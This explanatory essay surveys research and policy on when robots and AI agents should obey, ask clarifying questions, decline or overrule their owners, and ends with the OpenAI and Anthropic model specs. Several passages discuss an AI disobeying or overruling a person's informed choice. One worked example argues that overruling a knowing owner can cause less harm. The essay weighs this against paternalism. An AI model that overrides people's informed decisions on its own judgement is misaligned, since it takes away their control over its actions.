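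*EarlyCommit* (Khan, 2026) builds a simpler rule of this kind into a robot that interprets an instruction word by word. After each word, the robot estimates the probability that the speaker means each object in the scene. It acts as soon as one object's probability reaches a threshold τ, and otherwise waits for the next word or asks. The user sets τ, and so accepts a risk of 1 − τ that the robot chooses the wrong object. With τ at 0.9, the robot was right at least 92% of the times it acted on instructions containing words that were not in its training data, so its probabilities were a fair guide to its accuracy.

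A single threshold suits a job in which all mistakes are about equally bad. Under the dishwasher calculation, the robot would need to be 95% sure before loading the painted mug, but only 50% sure before loading the cheap one.

### When a robot does better by disobeying

A self-driving car should obey when its owner takes over because it is going too fast in the snow, but not when a child switches on manual driving by accident. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) use these examples to argue that obedience should have limits, and then work out what a robot can gain by disobeying.

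In their model, an owner gives a robot one order after another. She knows her own preferences, but the robot does not. Her orders follow the noisy-rational model, so some are mistakes. An obedient robot carries out every order. An inferring robot treats all orders so far, including the latest, as evidence of her preferences and does whatever is best according to its estimate. Its autonomy advantage is the extra reward it earns on average compared with an obedient robot.

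The inferring robot can gain this advantage only by disobeying, because when it follows an order it does exactly as well as the obedient robot. Milli and colleagues prove that a robot with a correct model of its owner never does worse on average than an obedient one, provided it acts on the probability-weighted average of her possible preferences. Such a robot can always choose to obey, so it departs from an order only when it expects another action to be better. It will obey every order only if the owner never makes a mistake.

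Suppose an owner values the green mug 1 point more than the blue one and has a rationality parameter of 1, so she asks for green 73% of the time and blue 27%. Once the robot has learned her preference, it brings the green mug every time. It disobeys 27% of her orders and gains an average of 0.27 points more per order than an obedient robot. With a rationality parameter of 3, it disobeys only 5% of her orders and gains 0.05 points. Careless owners therefore benefit most from a robot that disobeys in this way, but their orders are weaker evidence, so the robot takes longer to learn what they want. Simulations by Milli and colleagues showed both effects.

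The proof depends on the robot's model being correct. Suppose another owner leaves the same record, 73% green and 27% blue, but never makes a mistake. She likes coffee in the green mug and tea in the blue one, and drinks tea on 27% of mornings. A robot whose model leaves out the drink will treat the blue orders as mistakes and bring the green mug every time. If each wrong mug lowers her utility by 1, this robot does worse than an obedient one by an average of 0.27 per order.

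Milli and colleagues found the same problem when they gave the robot only some of the features that determined its owner's preferences. The robot obeyed less than it should have and sometimes did worse than one that always obeyed. When they added irrelevant features, it obeyed more than necessary but still did better than one that always obeyed. They therefore recommend giving a robot too many features rather than too few.

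They also propose a test for missing features. The robot obeys every order for an initial period, which lasted ten orders in their simulation. For each order separately, it finds the preferences that would make that order most probable and checks whether it would carry out the order if it acted on them. This check should nearly always succeed, but it fails when none of the preferences the robot can represent would make the order the best choice.

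For example, suppose a robot assumes that people care only about speed and cleanliness when it washes a mug. The dishwasher scores 1 on both, washing by hand scores 0 on both, and soaking scores −1 on both. No weighting of speed and cleanliness makes washing by hand the single best choice, so an owner who orders it probably cares about something else, such as the paint. A robot that receives many such orders should suspect that its model is incomplete and keep obeying. In the simulation, checking for such orders improved the results of a robot with missing features and did not harm one whose model was complete.

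The test would not help the tea drinker. With only two mugs, a liking for blue explains any single order for the blue one, so every order passes. The model also does not cover systematic errors, such as a lasting false belief that the painted mug is dishwasher-safe.

Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but should err on the side of obedience in the meantime. The robot in their model can't ask questions. A robot that could ask the tea drinker, "Don't you usually have the green one?" would learn which tea they wanted after one exchange.

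### What people prefer

Horter and colleagues report that their earlier study, *Should robots comply with our instructions or intentions?* (2026), found that in some circumstances people prefer a machine to act on what they intend rather than on their literal instructions.

Horter describes a robot that would do this with the help of a language model. When the robot detects a possible error, it uses the language model to infer what the person most likely meant, and it can check with them before acting. If someone asks for a tomato and the house has none, the robot could offer a similar ingredient. If the owner tells it to put dishes in the dishwasher and some are clearly unsuitable, it could ask whether the owner is sure. In both examples, the robot uses its guess to choose a question, which is less risky than acting on the guess.

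Zhang, Knibbe and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding and Communication Effort in Human-Robot Collaboration*, consider indirect requests such as "It's dark in here." This means the robot should turn on the lamp if the person is settling down to work in the evening, but open the curtains if it is early morning. Checking is not always welcome, but if the robot silently picks the wrong meaning, the person has to notice the mistake, undo it and explain again.

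In one study, 32 people worked with two robots on physical tasks. The robots interpreted what people wanted either correctly or incorrectly, and either confirmed their understanding aloud or simply acted. Participants found a robot easiest to work with when it understood them correctly and acted without comment. When a robot acted without comment and was wrong, they had to detect and repair the misunderstanding themselves. Spoken confirmation changed this pattern in tasks where an error would have serious consequences, and participants cared more about sharing the effort of communicating than about minimizing it.

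The burden of a question therefore varies. The same question may annoy a person when it is about an everyday mug and reassure them when it is about an heirloom. A confirmation can also take less effort to answer than a question. If the robot says "I'll turn on the lamp" and starts to do so, the person has to speak only if it is wrong. But this protects people only if they are listening and notice the error.

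### Choosing a useful question

AI agents often fail to ask useful questions. In AM-BENCH, they rarely asked about constraints that the instructions left out. *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when people phrase requests in their own way, using 74 web-browser tasks such as ordering food or booking a place to stay. A language model played 44 users, including experts, students and retired people. It rewrote each task in the user's words and answered the agent's questions.

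Nine models attempted the tasks. On average, they met 69% of the requirements when they received the original instructions and 44% when they received a simulated user's version. They could ask up to five questions per attempt, but they asked only 609 in total, fewer than one for every four attempts with a simulated user. Only 24% of the questions were about a requirement the user had left out.

Making agents ask more questions is not enough. Li and colleagues found that neither requiring OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to ask a question nor showing it the user's profile recovered the loss. In 59.9% of the cases that lost points, the agent had acted on what the user asked for and still got something wrong. Asking what the user wants can't help much in those cases, because the agent already knows and fails to deliver it.

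In another 11.2% of these cases, the agent lost points for stopping where the user had asked it to stop. One simulated user, a retiree, wanted to confirm a fixed price before the agent sent an offer to a freelancer. The agent stopped before sending it and the user gave it full marks, but this counted as a failure because the original task was to send the offer. Completing the task didn't always satisfy the user either. When agents fully completed a simulated user's task, they received the top rating only 62.7% of the time, compared with 84.1% for tasks in the original wording.

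A question is useful when the answer could change what the agent does. *CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of choosing between two flights on the same airline that arrive at different times. Asking when the traveller has to arrive could settle the choice, while asking which airline they prefer would reveal something about them but would not help to choose a flight.

CLEAT trains an agent to estimate this benefit. From the same point in a conversation, and with the same hidden goal for the user, the agent sometimes asks about a particular detail and sometimes carries on without that question. The value of the question is

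average result after asking − average result after carrying on.

A small network learns to predict how much each possible question would improve the results, after subtracting any penalty that the test assigns to questions. The agent asks the best question only if the predicted improvement is positive. In the dishwasher calculation, when a mistake is 10% likely, obeying has an expected loss of 2 and asking has a loss of 1, so asking is better by 1. When a mistake is only 1% likely, asking is worse by 0.8, so the robot should proceed without asking.

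The value of asking also depends on what the agent does with the answer. An agent that ignores the answer gains nothing, and one that misunderstands it may do worse than if it had never asked. Since training changes how well the agent uses answers, Huang and colleagues keep updating the predictions as it learns. With a 4-billion-parameter model, their method had the highest average score in all ten of their tests. Its largest reported lead over the next best method was 13.2 percentage points, on a travel task.

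The person must also be able to answer. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) studied this in reports of software bugs. When they removed information from the reports, an AI agent's success rate fell from 43.8% to 23.7%. Details of the error, such as an error message, seemed to be the most valuable information, although the margins of error overlapped.

They then had language models write questions about the incomplete reports, and counted a question as answerable if the complete report contained the answer. Answerable questions tended to concern things a user could observe. A user can say which web address appears in an error message, but probably not which part of the program's internal error handling failed. Similarly, the owner of the mug will know whether a friend painted it, but may not know what temperature the glaze can stand.

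Asking more questions often did not improve the results and sometimes made them worse, because the questions added irrelevant information. Vijayvargiya and colleagues trained a small model to ask about details that were important and answerable. An agent using this model's questions solved as many problems as one using questions from GPT-5, a much larger model, and used an average of 3.0 questions instead of 5.1.

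The simulated users who answered questions in these experiments probably differ from real ones. For example, the simulated user in the software study had the complete report and unlimited patience. A real user may have forgotten the error message, or may know something useful that isn't in the report.

### How a robot should decline

If a robot decides not to carry out an order, it should say why and, in many cases, let the person overrule it. Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, argue that giving reasons allows people to judge whether the machine is right and whether to insist. They propose the following rules for overriding a refusal:

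| The machine's reason for refusing | Can the user insist? |
|---|---|
| The task is impossible | No |
| It would endanger the user | Yes |
| It would endanger other people or the surroundings | No |
| It would damage the machine | In an emergency |
| It would be unethical, antisocial or illegal | Yes |
| It would be inefficient | In an emergency |

The distinction between danger to oneself and danger to others depends on consent. People can accept risks to themselves, but factory workers near a machine have not agreed to the risks its operator is willing to take. A surgeon may have good reason to insist on a risky procedure that a medical robot refuses to help with. A passenger on the way to hospital might likewise insist that a robot taxi make an illegal U-turn, as long as they understand that it is illegal and accept liability.

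The rule on unethical orders is harder to accept. One example from Slavkovik and colleagues is an order to send phishing emails, which try to trick people into revealing information such as passwords. The recipients have not consented either, so the reason for protecting factory workers should apply to them too.

How the robot explains a refusal also matters. Hanson, Briggs and colleagues (2025), in *Stealing Is Wrong… and Too Hard to Pull Off Successfully*, asked people which reply they preferred when a robot received an order that was both wrong and beyond its abilities. They concluded that the robot should consistently mention the norm the order would break, but mention its inability only in some contexts. If a robot says only that it can't steal a purse, people don't learn whether it would steal one if it could.

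Asking for details can give the same impression. "Which purse?" makes a robot sound ready to steal one. A robot therefore has to consider whether it would carry out an order before asking what the order means. In *Why and How Robots Should Say 'No'*, Briggs, Williams and colleagues argue that robots that use language must be able to reject orders that break moral norms and could harm people.

Most mistaken orders break no moral norm. If the robot hesitates to put the mug in the dishwasher, it should say that the wash will strip the paint. This warns an owner who thought the decoration was safe, and lets her correct the robot if she has washed the mug this way every week for years.

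### The objection from paternalism

Paternalism is interfering with people's choices for their own good. A robot that acts on its owner's presumed intention may seem paternalistic, since it puts its own judgement in place of her instruction. Horter and colleagues accept that there is the same danger of paternalism when a language model decides which human ratings to trust, but say their method reinterprets people's choices only in situations where long-running psychological experiments have found that people choose less rationally.

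This reply is strongest for questions with a right answer, such as the Linda problem. Experiments can show that people often go wrong in a certain kind of situation, but not that a particular person has done so. They also can't show whether someone ought to care more about crisps or about health. How serious the objection is depends on which error the person has made.

Correcting a slip respects what the speaker wants. An owner who says "blue" but means "green" has chosen the green mug, so a robot that brings it carries out her decision. But the robot may mistake a deliberate request for a slip, so if she repeats that she wants the blue mug, it should bring that one.

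**False beliefs.** In *On Liberty* (1859), the philosopher John Stuart Mill imagined a person about to cross a bridge without knowing it is unsafe. If there is no time for a warning, Mill thought, a bystander may pull the person back without really infringing their liberty, because the person does not want to fall into the river. But if an accident is possible but not certain, the bystander should warn the person and let them decide.

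In an example from Slavkovik and colleagues that resembles the bridge, a blind person tells a robot guide dog to go when the pedestrian light is green, but a driver is running the red light. The robot should refuse, and Slavkovik and colleagues would not let the owner override the refusal, although they generally let people accept danger to themselves. This owner does not know about the car and so has not accepted the danger. In the petrol example there is time to talk, so the robot should first tell the man what is in the bottle.

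A robot can fill a gap in an instruction without contradicting anything the person said. An owner who says "toss it wherever" about a sack of groceries hasn't asked for the eggs to be broken, so the robot doesn't overrule her by setting the sack down gently. But it can still impose its own standards when it fills a gap, for example by throwing away old letters when asked to tidy the living room. The less certain it is that the owner would agree, the more reason it has to ask first or choose an action she can undo.

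**Overestimated ability.** If the owner wrongly believes she can make a soufflé, the robot can tell her that her last few collapsed and offer to help. It has less reason to stop her, because people learn by attempting things they cannot yet do, she may enjoy trying, and the robot may be wrong about her chances. Stopping her is easier to defend if failure would be dangerous and there is no time to explain, as when she is about to lift something that could crush her.

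**Acting against one's values.** The objection is strongest here. If the owner knows what the wash will do and the robot still washes the mug by hand, it overrules her informed decision.

Comparing expected harms can still favour overruling her. Suppose she has heard about the paint and replied "I know, go ahead", and the robot thinks there is a 50% chance that she will regret it. If losing the paint does her 20 points of harm when she regrets it, obeying does 10 on average. If being overruled would do her 5 points of harm through resentment, whether or not she would have regretted the wash, overruling her is less harmful. An opponent of paternalism would answer that the lost paint should not count against obeying once she has knowingly accepted it, or that overruling a knowing choice is far worse than 5 points suggests. The calculation can't settle this disagreement, which is about what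 numbers to put into it.

A defender of intervention may reply that the robot would be serving the person's own values. This is more convincing for someone trying to quit smoking than for someone who made a passing remark about crisps. But Huckleberry Finn's considered principle was worse than the act that broke it, and a robot could likewise support a person's bad principle over a better impulse.

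The owner can give the robot better grounds for refusing by deciding in advance. If she told it on Monday to refuse her crisps after dinner even if she asked for them, refusing on Friday follows her own instruction. But she may have changed her mind since, so a reasonable compromise is for the robot to remind her of the rule, wait a few minutes, and bring the crisps if she still wants them.

### What AI developers tell their models to do

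OpenAI sets out its policy for these cases in its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which announced the version of October 29, 2026, argues that as models take more consequential actions, they need to understand people's intentions and values well enough to use good judgement where their instructions give no guidance, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight.

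According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the new version of OpenAI's Model Spec organises its guidance around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. It also updates the chain of command, which determines which instructions apply when they conflict. OpenAI sets the limits, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within the bounds set by both. A new part on context explains how a model should use conversations, memories and other evidence to understand what people intend and prefer. Under the value of human agency, models should strengthen people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

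In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI also argues against having a model follow only the instructions it considers good for people. The company says that benefiting humanity is its own goal, and that it does not want its models to pursue that goal autonomously. If it trained them to obey only the instructions that fit the company's view of what is good for society, it would be making moral decisions for a great many people. It prefers models that follow the chain of command, even when some people would disagree with the result in a particular case.

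This leaves a good deal to judgement. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) finds the new version much like the old one in philosophy and practice, and considers the old one solid. His main new criticism is that in many of the added examples, several considerations already support the same answer, so the examples do not show a model what to do in difficult cases. An owner who knowingly ruins her mug is a difficult case because faithfulness to what she said, care for what she values and respect for her agency can conflict.

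Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, publishes a similar document that it calls a constitution. In the January 2026 version, Anthropic asks Claude to interpret requests neither too literally nor too liberally. For example, someone who asks for a word that means "happy" may want several options, while someone who asks for help with the flow of an essay probably doesn't want new content. If Claude notices other bugs while fixing one, it should point them out but need not fix them.

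The constitution also covers choices people make knowingly. If a user wants Claude to fix a fault in a way Claude disagrees with, Claude can voice its concerns but should do it the user's way. When someone wants help with something legal that endangers only themselves, Claude should weigh their welfare against their autonomy and generally favour autonomy. A robot that followed this policy would tell the owner about the paint, and put the mug in the dishwasher if she still wanted it there.
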